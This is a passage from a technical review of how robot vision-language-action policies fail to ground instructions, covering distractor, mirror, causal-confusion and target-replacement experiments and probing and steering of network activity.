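With $\omega$ above 1, this exaggerates the difference the instruction makes. π0.5's contact with the requested object rose from 30.8% to 40.5%, or to 46.3% when a separate policy trained without instructions supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$. Even with the separate policy, the gripper touched the old object in 52.2% of attempts.

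### Colour and shape

A familiar object has a particular colour, shape and texture, and it isn't obvious which of these matters. In a BeTTER task that involved packing a fruit lunch, the experimenters replaced a red apple with a red block in the same place. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that policies frequently grasped the block. It attributes this partly to reliance on superficial features such as colour and partly to memory of the location.

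The experiment can't separate the effects of colour and location, because the block matched the apple in both. Testing a green block in the apple's place and a red block somewhere else would have separated them. π0.5 left the block alone in 85% of attempts, so in this simple scene colour and location together were usually not enough to trigger a grasp. Shape or texture must also have mattered.

Another task removed location as a clue. The robot had to clear rubbish such as crumpled napkins and cans from an office desk, and leave useful things such as a computer mouse or an intact mug. The experimenters used only layouts absent from training and measured the distractor grasp rate, the share of grasps that went to objects the robot should have left. All three policies, including π0.5, had substantial rates.

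Memorised positions can't readily explain these errors, since the positions were new. But a napkin and a mouse differ in colour, shape, size and texture, so the test doesn't show which feature misled the policies, if any single one did. The paper's explanation is that the policies fell back on "blind grasping" of any noticeable object within reach.

### Whatever is within reach

The simplest test of that idea is to put one object on a table and ask the robot for a different one. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, using a real robot arm with ketchup, mustard, a bag of coffee and a bottle of olive oil. They made 20 attempts for each of the 16 pairings of requested object and object on the table. The robot should have picked up the object in the four matching pairs and stayed still in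 the other 12.

π0, π0.5 and a variant called π0-FAST usually picked up whatever was there. In almost all the mismatched pairs their pick-up rates stayed high, often above 75%. There was no clutter, and no second object to confuse with the first. Resemblance is an unlikely explanation too, because a ketchup bottle looks little like a bag of coffee.

The training data make the result less surprising. Vo and colleagues had fine-tuned the policies (trained them further for this task) on 2,000 demonstrations, 250 for each of eight groceries. Every scene contained a single grocery item next to a bin, so the rule "put whatever is on the table in the bin" fits all 2,000. Because no demonstration showed the robot keeping still, a policy might have detected the mismatch but had no learned response to it.

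Trials with several objects avoid that problem, because the right action is one the robot has practised. Vo and colleagues placed the requested item among one, four or seven others and made 100 attempts at each level. All the policies succeeded at least 80% of the time when the target was alone, but the ordinary ones fell below 10% as distractors were added. With four distractors, π0 succeeded in 5% of attempts. A robot that picked one of the five objects at random and handled it properly would have succeeded in 20%. The clutter must therefore have done more than make the choice of object random, and it may also have disrupted the grasp itself.

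The remedy in the same paper hides everything except the requested object. One program outlines each object in the camera image and labels it with a number. A vision-language model then picks the numbers that match the instruction, and the system blanks out the rest of the picture. It converts what remains into a depth map, which keeps the object's shape but drops its colour and texture. The policy, fine-tuned on the same 2,000 demonstrations, receives only this depth map.

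With this method, the robot correctly refrained in about 95% of 100 attempts with the requested object absent, compared with about 40% for π0.5 and 10–15% for the other ordinary policies. It also picked the right object in around 80% of attempts with seven distractors. Most of the gain came from the blanking. With four distractors, basic blanking raised π0's success from 5% to 71%, better matching between the two cameras raised it to 83%, and the depth map added only two more points. The depth map helped more with groceries absent from training, raising success from 70% to 78%.

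These figures don't show that the policy learned what ketchup is. A policy that grasps whatever it finds will behave correctly if ketchup is the only thing in its picture, and will do nothing if the picture is empty. The vision-language model now identifies the object, so its errors become the robot's errors. Vo and colleagues found that the system struggles in dense clutter, where the outlining program may merge neighbouring objects. Each round of computation also took longer, at 0.78 seconds with π0 compared with 0.15 seconds for π0 alone, although shortcuts limited the increase in total task time to about 13%.

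### Reflections

In a mirror, a robot can see something that has the right colour and shape but isn't there. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added mirrors to eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding clothes. They tested four robot policies, with 15 attempts per task in each condition, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with five attempts per task. Astra received the camera images and chose positions for the grippers, and separate software planned the arms' paths.

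Without mirrors, the five systems succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of attempts. The experimenters then added one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a mirrored tabletop. Averaged over the three conditions, success fell by 40.6 to 56.7 percentage points for the four robot policies and by 10.8 points for Astra (95% interval 1.7 to 20.0).

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the trials for two policies with matte panels of the same size and position. They report how many of the 120 matched pairs failed only with the mirror and how many failed only with the panel. Those counts, together with the mirror results, give the panels' success rates:

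| Policy | Nothing added | One panel | One mirror | Two panels | Two mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one mirror, most of the drop in score comes from the presence of a panel, reflective or not. For WALL-OSS, a plain panel accounts for about 42 of the 46 points lost. The evidence that reflections themselves cause errors is much stronger with two mirrors, which lowered WALL-OSS's score by 19 points more than two matte panels did, and Awomo-0.5's by over 32 points more.

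Collisions don't explain that difference. At least half of the attempts that failed with mirrors, but succeeded both with panels and with nothing added, involved no contact with either surface. When the robot touched a mirror, it tended to stay in contact longer than with a panel. In seven such failures by Awomo-0.5 with two mirrors, the arm spent 32% of the time touching a mirror, compared with 5% for the panels. We would expect this if the robot were reaching for an object that appears to be behind the glass, though seven attempts are very few.

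Liu and colleagues distinguish reaching for a reflection, which they call phantom targeting, from misjudging where the real object is. The model treats an image as an object only in the first case. They describe their evidence as "consistent with" both, and many of the failures could be either.

The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, yet it produced the largest single drop. A policy called Rex-M1 Preview fell from 66.7% to 4.2%. Another policy, VPP2, succeeded in 97.8% of 45 attempts at three tasks on an ordinary table, and never lifted a closed gripper without having enclosed its target. On the mirrored table, it succeeded in only 4.4% of attempts and lifted a closed gripper without having enclosed its target in 95.6%. VPP2 clearly had the skill to do the tasks, so the new surface must have misdirected it.

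It is less certain whether the reflections misdirected it or merely the table's unfamiliar look, because there was no comparison with an unfamiliar matte tabletop. In Vo and colleagues' grocery experiments, ordinary policies typically dropped 10 to 15 points when coloured paper was scattered on the table, and more with a new tablecloth. The four robot policies dropped much further on the mirrored table, by 42 to 63 points, which suggests that reflections did matter, although the robots and tasks were different.

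Telling the policies about the mirror didn't reliably help. In one set of trials, a board hid the real cups and blocks from the main camera, which could see only their reflections. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 each still failed all 15 attempts when given an added sentence explaining that the visible objects were virtual images. Astra succeeded once in five attempts without the hint and not at all with it.

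### Narrow training as an explanation

Most of these policies had been fine-tuned on a small set of tasks before the test, often in simulation. This may make them unusually prone to such errors, in which case the results are weak evidence about robots with broader training.

There is good evidence that LIBERO in particular rewards memorization. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* compared versions of a policy that differed in their earlier training. One with no pretraining on robot data scored 97.4% on LIBERO, and one with extensive pretraining on robot data, images and text scored 97.2%. On CALVIN, a benchmark whose test environment differs from the training ones, the extensively pretrained version completed an average of 4.1 tasks in a row, and the other completed 3.7. Training on LIBERO therefore does little to make a policy keep whatever it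 learned earlier about objects.

The mirror results support the same conclusion. The four robot policies had been prepared for RoboDojo, the benchmark that supplied the tasks. Astra received no demonstrations of those tasks, and its performance fell far less. This is weak evidence, because Astra also differs from the policies in size, training and how it controls the arm. Liu and colleagues warn against ranking the systems, which had different limits on how long they could try. On the mirrored table, the share of Astra's attempts with an empty grasp still rose from two in 15 to four in 15.

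The same kinds of error occur on real robots, so simulation itself can't be the cause. The grocery and fruit experiments used physical arms. Liu and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, with ten attempts at each of four tasks per condition. Its success rate fell from 77.5% to 52.5% beside an upright mirror and to 27.5% on a mirrored table. It stacked one block on another in eight of ten attempts on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

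However, all these real robots' policies also had narrow fine-tuning. The grocery policies were fine-tuned with only one item on the table, and the fruit policy on 100 demonstrations in four arrangements. So the part of the objection about narrow training still holds, and it limits what we can conclude from these experiments about a policy used straight after broad training. It matters less for robots in practice, because fine-tuning on a modest set of demonstrations is a common way to adapt a policy to a new robot or workplace. π0 and π0.5 made these errors despite broad pretraining.

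If narrow fine-tuning is to blame, more varied fine-tuning should help. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested this by fine-tuning π0.5 on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks, with objects moved, obstacles added, cameras shifted and the robot starting from different positions. On altered versions of tasks held out from this training, average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of the improvement came on tests with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. When the object had moved, success rose only from 61.9% to 68.8%.

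## Choosing the wrong action

A robot can pick up the right sponge and still do the wrong thing with it. It may have a faulty concept of the action, such as wiping or pouring, it may have no memory of how much of the task is done, or it may choose the right action but control the arm badly. Each fault needs a different fix, but they can look alike from outside, and for some of the best-known failures the evidence doesn't settle which one occurred.

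### Causal confusion

Demonstrations record what an expert did but not why, so a policy trained on them can mistake something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well. But when the network is driving and approaches a pedestrian, the light is off, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off. A network that can't see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian as its cue instead, and drives better.

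This is shortcut learning in which the misleading feature is an effect of the very action the network has to predict. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the difference in terms of probabilities:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})\approx 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=P(\text{brake})\ll 1$$

Here $do(\text{light on})$ means that somebody switches the light on, rather than just seeing that it is on. Switching it on would not make an expert brake. The network learns the first probability from recordings, but a self-driving car needs the second.

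To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Pong from demonstrations. In one version, a number on the screen showed the player's previous action. With that number, the network predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored worse when it played. They also cite another group's experiment with driving in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and needed an average of 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3.

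The paper's remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then run it with different subsets and keep the one that yields the most reward. This took only tens of attempts on two simple control tasks. Dropout, a less demanding method, hides inputs at random during training. It helped less on those two tasks, and it helped in only one of three video games.

Researchers have since found separate fixes for several versions of the problem, but Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They also prove that more data can't remove one version. Suppose a person takes over whenever a robot errs, and a small add-on network learns to correct the main policy. Its training target is the difference between the person's action $a_h$ and the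 policy's action $a_b$:

$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b$$

If the add-on also receives $a_b$ as an input, it can produce the second term by copying. It then has to learn the person's whole action from the images, so it replaces the main policy instead of correcting it.

Guo and colleagues withhold $a_b$ from the add-on. With two hours of human corrections, their full method raised π0.5's success at inserting a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. The proof alone doesn't explain this gain, because it allows the add-on to be any function. Wherever the images already determine $a_b$, the same argument applies without that input. In practice, the add-on is probably too small to compute $a_b$ from the images.

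### A robot that could not start moving

Joint positions can mislead a policy much as the brake light does. In the forum essay *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an entrant in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which simulated robots do household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, describes a policy with an excellent validation loss, meaning it closely predicted the movements in held-out demonstrations. But when the policy controlled the robot, the robot jittered in place and occasionally jerked violently.

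According to the essay, the policy had learned to continue whatever motion was already under way. This works well on recordings because the demonstrator is usually moving. For example, if one moment in 100 is the start of a movement, a policy that always continues will be right in the other 99. But it can't start a robot moving from rest, because there is no motion to continue.

The entrant's team used dropout, hiding the joint positions 60% of the time at first and less often later, so that the policy had to learn from the camera images. The essay presents this as the solution but doesn't compare scores with and without it. It also describes the robot walking through doorways and retrying failed grasps, so the robot did learn to set off, but its final score was only 1.78%. The winner scored 26% on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, which gives partial credit for unfinished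 tasks and lists no entry at 1.78%.

The jittering was a control failure. The robot never got far enough to tidy anything incorrectly, so we can't infer anything from the jittering about the policy's concept of tidying a bedroom.

Instead of hiding joint positions, designers can feed them into the vision-language model. This gave the best results in *VLANeXt Family* (2026), a comparison of policy designs. The paper suggests that feeding such information directly into the part that produces movements may make the policy rely less on images and instructions.

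### Losing track of the task

Many policies choose each movement from the current observations alone, which can't work for some tasks. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the entry that won the 2025 challenge. In one of its tasks, the robot lifts a radio and later puts it back, and the camera images at those two moments look nearly identical. If the demonstrations show lifting after half of these images and lowering after the other half, a policy without memory can only guess. The lack of memory is clearly at fault, because neither better recognition nor a steadier arm would help the policy distinguish the two moments.

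Larchenko and colleagues divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the policy, a modified π0.5, to predict the current one. Single predictions were unreliable, and early in the radio task some jumped ahead to stage 9. So the system advanced only when at least two of the last three predictions were for the next stage, and it gave the resulting stage to the policy as an extra input. The team made few controlled comparisons, so it is unknown how much stage tracking contributed to the win. Clumsy grasping and releasing caused about a third of the failures the team labelled in 15 of the 50 tasks. The next most common failure was losing track of the order of steps, which included stopping too early.

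The other entrant's robot had a related problem. Its policy replanned constantly and averaged the overlapping plans, and it succeeded in roughly 30% of navigation attempts. When it carried out 50 actions, about two seconds of movement, before replanning, it succeeded in every attempt. The essay attributes the earlier failures to a lack of memory, since halfway through a doorway the policy might treat the door as closed and try to open it again. This is plausible, but averaging may have caused some of the failures by itself, because the average of a path to the left of a table and a path to the right runs into the table.

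Giving the policy a full record of its past could worsen its performance, as it did for the driving network that received the car's recent path. A stage number is a useful compromise because it tracks progress without revealing the last movement, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot is ready for the next stage. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) cites research with π0.5 in which completing one skill did not always create the conditions the next skill required.

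### π0 in a kitchen

GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025) reports more than 300 trials of a version of π0 at the University of Pennsylvania, mostly in a kitchen. The results are dated, since the model has had successors up to π0.7, but they include several instructive wrong actions. The testers improvised tasks, an approach they called "vibe checks", and the robot got 42.3% of the way through a task on average. Where GRASP Lab gives the number of trials for a particular test, it is only 3, 4 or 12. It gives no number for the drawer, pot, toilet and nonsense cases below.

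When told to open a drawer, the robot sometimes took hold of the handle and froze. According to GRASP Lab, this happened because robots in the training data were mostly still while holding a handle, and π0 always chose the most common action for a given image. Since staying still leaves the image unchanged, π0 keeps making the same choice. π0's developers suggested adding some randomness to its choices. If π0 had a 10% chance of pulling at each decision, for example, the robot would have about a 12% chance of still being frozen after 20 decisions.

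The robot's concept of opening seems sound, because it grasped the correct handle and, in another trial, pulled a drawer fully open. Remembering how long it had been waiting might have helped. However, π0 also stopped briefly whenever its output failed to decode into a valid movement. This software problem may have caused some of the freezes, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

The robot succeeded only 20% of the time when asked to "pour water into the pot", and it tended to pick up the pot instead of the water bottle. It could lift the pot, so control isn't the obvious problem. The policy may have had a poor concept of pouring and not connected it with lifting the container that holds the water. Or it may have picked up the pot because the instruction names no other container. It got 70% of the way through "pour water from the silver cup to the pink bowl", which names both containers,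 although the cup was empty. Repeating the original test with "pour water from the bottle into the pot" would help to separate the two explanations.

With a toy toilet, the policy succeeded 0% of the time when told to "close the toilet" and 100% of the time when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". The arm could close the lid, so neither control nor the closing movement was at fault. The policy apparently failed to link the shorter instruction to the lid, which is a failure of grounding. The longer instruction adds both a part and a colour, so we can't tell which one helped. Chance is also hard to rule out. If the testers had tried each wording three times and three of the six attempts had succeeded, all three successes would fall on the longer wording by chance one time in 20.

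Some separate evidence suggests that naming the part matters. *GroundBench* (2026) asked eight vision-language models what a robot should do with an object in a picture. When the question didn't name the relevant part, no model did better than always giving the same answer regardless of the image. Naming the part raised accuracy by 32 to 63 percentage points. The models may still not have understood how the object works, since a word like "lid" already suggests closing.

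The π0 policy picked up marker pens when given a long string of random letters. Pens make up 16.67% of the objects in its fine-tuning dataset, and GRASP Lab suggests that the policy falls back on familiar objects. But it reached for blocks when given "xxx", so the frequency of pens can't be the whole explanation. These trials can't show whether the policy has a faulty concept of any particular action, because the instructions didn't name an action.

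### Right object, wrong routine

The clearest case of a wrong action comes from *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025), which tested four policies on a two-armed robot. In one trial, the robot was told to "put sponge in pot" but started the routine for cleaning a dish. Both tasks use the sponge, so mistaking it for another object wouldn't explain the error, and neither would a slip of the gripper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to habits learned from the training data that didn't match the instruction. The policy may also have misinterpreted "put", or ignored the words and relied on what the scene looked like.

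π0 had similar trouble with direction. It made no progress when GRASP Lab asked it to fold a newspaper from right to left, because it always tried to fold from left to right. Yet it got 80% of the way through folding a T-shirt from right to left. So the policy could sometimes fold in the requested direction, but whether it did may have depended on the object.

The way engineers encode movements may blur the differences between verbs. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify the verb in 27,271 robot demonstrations. Images of the start and end provided most of the information, but the movement added some, especially for "move" and "put", whose results can look alike. Many policies, including the version of π0 that GRASP Lab tested, represent movements as tokens. Li and colleagues found that tokens retain less information about the verb than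 the original movements do, and that they generally retain less when the movements are compressed more.

They then trained a tokenizer to preserve the link with language. The average success rate in SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, was 71.9%, compared with 42.7% with a similar tokenizer that lacked this training. But SimplerEnv has fewer than ten tasks, so it offers few chances to test one verb against another. The better encoding may therefore have helped for reasons unrelated to verbs.

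### The intention-action gap

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces INT-ACT, a benchmark designed to measure a robot's choice of action separately from its ability to carry it out. The benchmark extends SimplerEnv to 50 tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. It records whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any moment (which the paper calls intention), whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task. The table gives the results for π0 after fine-tuning.

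| Condition | Came close to the correct object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| Unfamiliar object to put it on | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Reworded action | 88.9% | 63.9% | 38.5% |
| Indirect description, with distracting objects | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

Fang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that policies can still identify roughly what to do in unfamiliar conditions but can't reliably do it, which they call the intention-action gap. The strongest example comes from tasks with an unfamiliar destination, such as a wheel instead of a plate. The gripper always came close to the correct object, but the completion rate was about half that of the original tasks.

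The gap between intention and completion also appeared on the original tasks, where the policy failed more than half the time despite nearly perfect intention. Its completion rate was no lower when it had to pick up an unfamiliar object. Some changes did affect intention, though. When the instruction was "put rabbit's favorite vegetable on plate" and a toy rabbit lay on the table, π0 often went for the wrong object.

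The intention score can also be too high, since a policy that reaches for whatever is nearby will do well if there is little else on the table. It covers only the object to pick up, so a policy that doesn't recognize the wheel as the destination can still score perfectly by approaching the carrot. Among attempts that included a grasp, roughly 61% succeeded on the original tasks and 37% with an unfamiliar destination. The benchmark doesn't show whether the policy failed to identify the destination or the carrot was harder to balance there.

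Some of the results are hard to assign to either understanding or control. Changing only the destination altered the success rate for grasping the same object by up to 40%, although the robot should grip a carrot the same way wherever the carrot is going. Rewording "put carrot on plate" as "pick up the carrot and drop it off on the plate" also lowered success, although the task required the same movement. Further training on paraphrases restored the intention score to 98.6%, meaning the gripper nearly always approached the right object, but rewording still cut success from 56.6% to 45.1%.

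## What the network encodes and what steers its actions

When a robot told to fetch the milk picks up the ketchup, its network may have failed to represent the milk, or it may have represented the milk correctly but the representation had too little influence on the arm. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but the repairs differ, because more practice at recognizing milk won't help a network that already recognizes it.

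Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, investigated this with target replacement, which changes only the object named in the instruction. They tested four policies: two vision-language-action models (π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7) and two world-action models (FastWAM and LingBot-VA). World-action models learn to predict future video frames as well as actions.

### Asking for a different object

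The simulated trials used LIBERO-Object, the part of LIBERO in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. Each of its ten scenes contains six items, one of which is the original target. Jiang and colleagues asked for each of the other five in turn. All five were visible, within reach and had appeared in the training data. On real robots, they used six layouts of the same six objects.

| Setting and policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the old target | Completed the old task |
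|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A policy that picked one of the six objects at random would have chosen the requested one in about 17% of trials, so all four policies did worse than chance. Learning to predict video didn't help the world-action models. The new word had some effect on π0.5, but it disrupted the movement more often than it redirected it to the requested object. π0.5 completes 98.2% of these tasks with the original instruction, but it completed the old task in only 69.5% of trials when the instruction named something else.

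### Reading the instruction from the network's activity

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. To build one, Jiang and colleagues ran π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 on a scene and recorded the activity at the positions in the network that hold the words of the instruction. They averaged these into one list of numbers $x$ per layer, then fitted weights $W$ and $b$ that give each object $c$ a score:

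$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_c\,(x^\top W+b)_c$$

The probe's prediction is the object with the highest score. The network stayed frozen, and the test used pairings of scene and instruction that were not in the probe's training data. LIBERO-Object has ten possible targets, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The probes identified the requested object with essentially perfect accuracy in both policies, in simulation and on real robots, before and after fine-tuning. Other probes identified the scene almost as reliably.

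This result rules out that the network loses the word "milk" altogether. But the word enters the network at exactly the positions the probe reads, so the probe may be recovering little more than the input. The result doesn't show that the network has connected the word to the carton on the table.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, which is the standard objection to probes. A car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but the engine doesn't use the gauge. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that probes could identify the type of prompt a policy had received, such as a correct, blank or negated one, with over 99% accuracy, even where the prompt made little difference to behaviour. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

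### From the word to the movement

The layerwise action lens examines activity closer to the movement. π0.5 turns random numbers into a movement in ten steps, each of which passes through 18 layers. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's output into an adjustment to the movement. The lens applies that conversion after every layer, which gives 180 provisional movements per decision.

Jiang and colleagues recorded one successful attempt per policy. At every point where the policy had replanned, they ran it again on the same images and the same random numbers but with a different instruction $q$, without carrying out the result. They then measured how far each provisional movement $\hat{a}$ was from the one for the original instruction:

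$$D_q^{(s,l)}=\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|\hat{a}_q^{(s,l)}-\hat{a}_{\text{orig}}^{(s,l)}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $s$ is the refinement step, $l$ the layer and $d$ the number of values compared. If the instruction had no influence, $D$ would be zero everywhere. In all four policies, naming an object absent from the scene changed the movement least, naming another visible object changed it more, and a random sentence generally changed it most. So the words reach the part of the network that produces movements. But $D$ measures the size of a change, not its direction, so the provisional movement could shift a long way without getting closer to the milk.

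The size of a change in a network's internal activity can also be a poor guide to its effect on the network's actions. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered instructions from 10,000 moments in LIBERO demonstrations. In GR00T N1.7, swapping a direction word, such as "left" for "right", barely changed the overall pattern of internal activity but had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement. Replacing an object's name with that of something absent from the scene had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. These estimates come from a fast approximation, which agreed closely with exact tests on GR00T N1.7 (correlation of 0.95) but not on π0.5 (0.09).

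Jiang and colleagues also analysed attention, the operation by which each position in the network gathers information from others. They estimated how much of the information reaching the movement positions came from the instruction. For π0.5, the share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, the corresponding figures were 18.5% to 23.4%, 13.5% and about 12%.

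They regard these contributions as weak, but a small share can still matter. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate on RoboTwin from 72.8% to 48.9%, even though the instruction's share was only 1.7%. An instruction also takes up only a few dozen positions, while the images take up hundreds or thousands. In π0.5, the image positions also take in information from the instruction, so some of the instruction's influence is counted as visual.

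Fine-tuning changed how π0.5 arranges this information. Instructions that named the same object produced similar activity before fine-tuning, whereas afterwards activity in the middle layers was similar when the scene was the same. This fits the model's behaviour, since a network that organizes information by scene might well choose its actions by scene, but Jiang and colleagues state that none of their analyses establishes a cause.

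### When training makes the words necessary

Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the instructions. They either replaced the object names with random nouns, such as "volcano", or replaced the whole instruction with an irrelevant sentence, then counted how often the robot still completed the original task.

| Policy | Object: original | Object: random nouns | Object: random sentence | Goal: original | Goal: random nouns | Goal: random sentence |
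|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% | 97.5% | 75.2% | 4.0% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 97.0% | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 83.4% | 49.2% | 97.2% | 61.4% | 12.0% |

Corrupting the instruction did by far the most harm on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene, so the instruction has to supply the $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits that identify the task. In LIBERO-Object, the scene already identifies the task, so the instruction adds no information. When given a random sentence in place of the instruction, the policies did about as badly on LIBERO-Goal as policies given no instruction.

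Each policy had been fine-tuned on all of LIBERO, so the same network depended on the words in one scene and hardly used them to choose a target in another. The training objective encourages this because using the words doesn't improve the match to the demonstrated movement when the image alone is enough. Random nouns hurt performance less than random sentences on LIBERO-Goal, probably because the verb and the rest of the sentence often still identified the task.

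The data don't explain everything. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence also lowered π0.5's success rate by about 33 points on LIBERO-Object, where the change removed no information the policy needed. The unfamiliar wording must have disrupted the policy in some other way. Policies also differ widely on the same tasks. Grant and colleagues found that with a blank instruction on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of attempts, π0.5 in 31.6%, and a small policy called SmolVLA in none of 500.

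### Changing the activity instead of reading it

One way to answer the objection to probes is to alter the network's activity and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), presented at the Conference on Robot Learning, did this for ideas such as speed and direction. It used the model's vocabulary to find parts of the network that corresponded to these ideas, then strengthened those parts while the policy was running. This changed the robot's movement without further training. So the network uses some features that correspond to words, but evidence about speed does not show that it also uses a feature for an object's identity.

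Grant and colleagues replaced much more of the activity. They recorded a policy's activity during task A, then put the robot in a different scene with the instruction for task B and overwrote the policy's activity with the recording at every moment. For π0.5, the movement resembled task A more than task B in 99.6% of cases, and the robot completed task B in 2.6% of attempts. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA. On a real arm running π0.5, the recording made the robot do the recorded task in all 26 attempts with one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the other. Random changes of the same size did so in 1 of 48 attempts.

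The experimenters then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording and grasped either the wrong block or nothing. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. But they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that produce the movement, where the movement is nearly finished, so one would expect the arm to replay the recorded movement and go to the old place. Without the recording, the same policy moved the arm to the object's new position.

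A different edit in the same paper is better evidence about instructions. Grant and colleagues gave the policies no instruction and instead edited activity in the vision-language part of the network, at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of five policies, this restored the choice of the right task, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. So the activity at these positions can determine what the robot does. This doesn't explain why it so often fails to do so when the instruction conflicts with a familiar scene.

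### Two routes from the word to the arm

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for π0.5. The part of the model that produces movements can use the word "milk" directly. It can also use the image patches, which have already taken in information from the word, so the patches that show the milk may encode that the instruction named it. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, leaving the images and the instruction unchanged.

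The main test comes from LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks described earlier. It swaps the requested object with another, so a different object is in its usual place. The table shows the results of 200 attempts at five tasks.

| Route blocked | Gripper first closed on the moved object | Gripper first closed at its usual place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
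| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The count for the moved object leaves out two tasks in which it had moved to a place where other tasks keep their target, since the arm might have gone there out of habit. The count of completed tasks includes them.)

Without the route through the image, the robot never found the moved object, so π0.5 must ordinarily use this information. This answers the objection to probes, at least for this policy and these tasks. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct grasps and raised completed tasks from 15 to 81. The direct route therefore pulls the arm towards the place where the object stood in training, and it usually overrides the route through the image. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the gripper still closed on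 the right object in 199 of 200 attempts. In the demonstrations, both routes lead to the same spot, so training did not favour the better one.

Other policies seem to have a poorer representation to begin with. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the position holding an object's name attended to the object after it had moved. In π0.5, this attention averaged 6.4 times the average for the whole image. In π0 it was only 0.8 times, so attention from the name didn't single out the object. With the direct route blocked, π0 grasped at the usual place in 198 of 200 attempts. The gap in attention between the two models existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so it must come from their earlier training.

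Even π0.5 locates some objects better than others. Its attention reliably followed the name for alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, but not for BBQ sauce. *Encoded but Not in Control* illustrates misdirected attention with an instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, where π0.5's attention and gripper both stayed on the tomato sauce. This example may not be typical, because π0.5 locates BBQ sauce badly.

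The two routes also make the target replacement results harder to interpret. Every LIBERO-Object task puts its target in one of two fixed places. If the milk and the ketchup usually stood in the same place, a robot that goes to the ketchup when asked for milk may have ignored the new word, or it may have used the word to go to milk's usual place.

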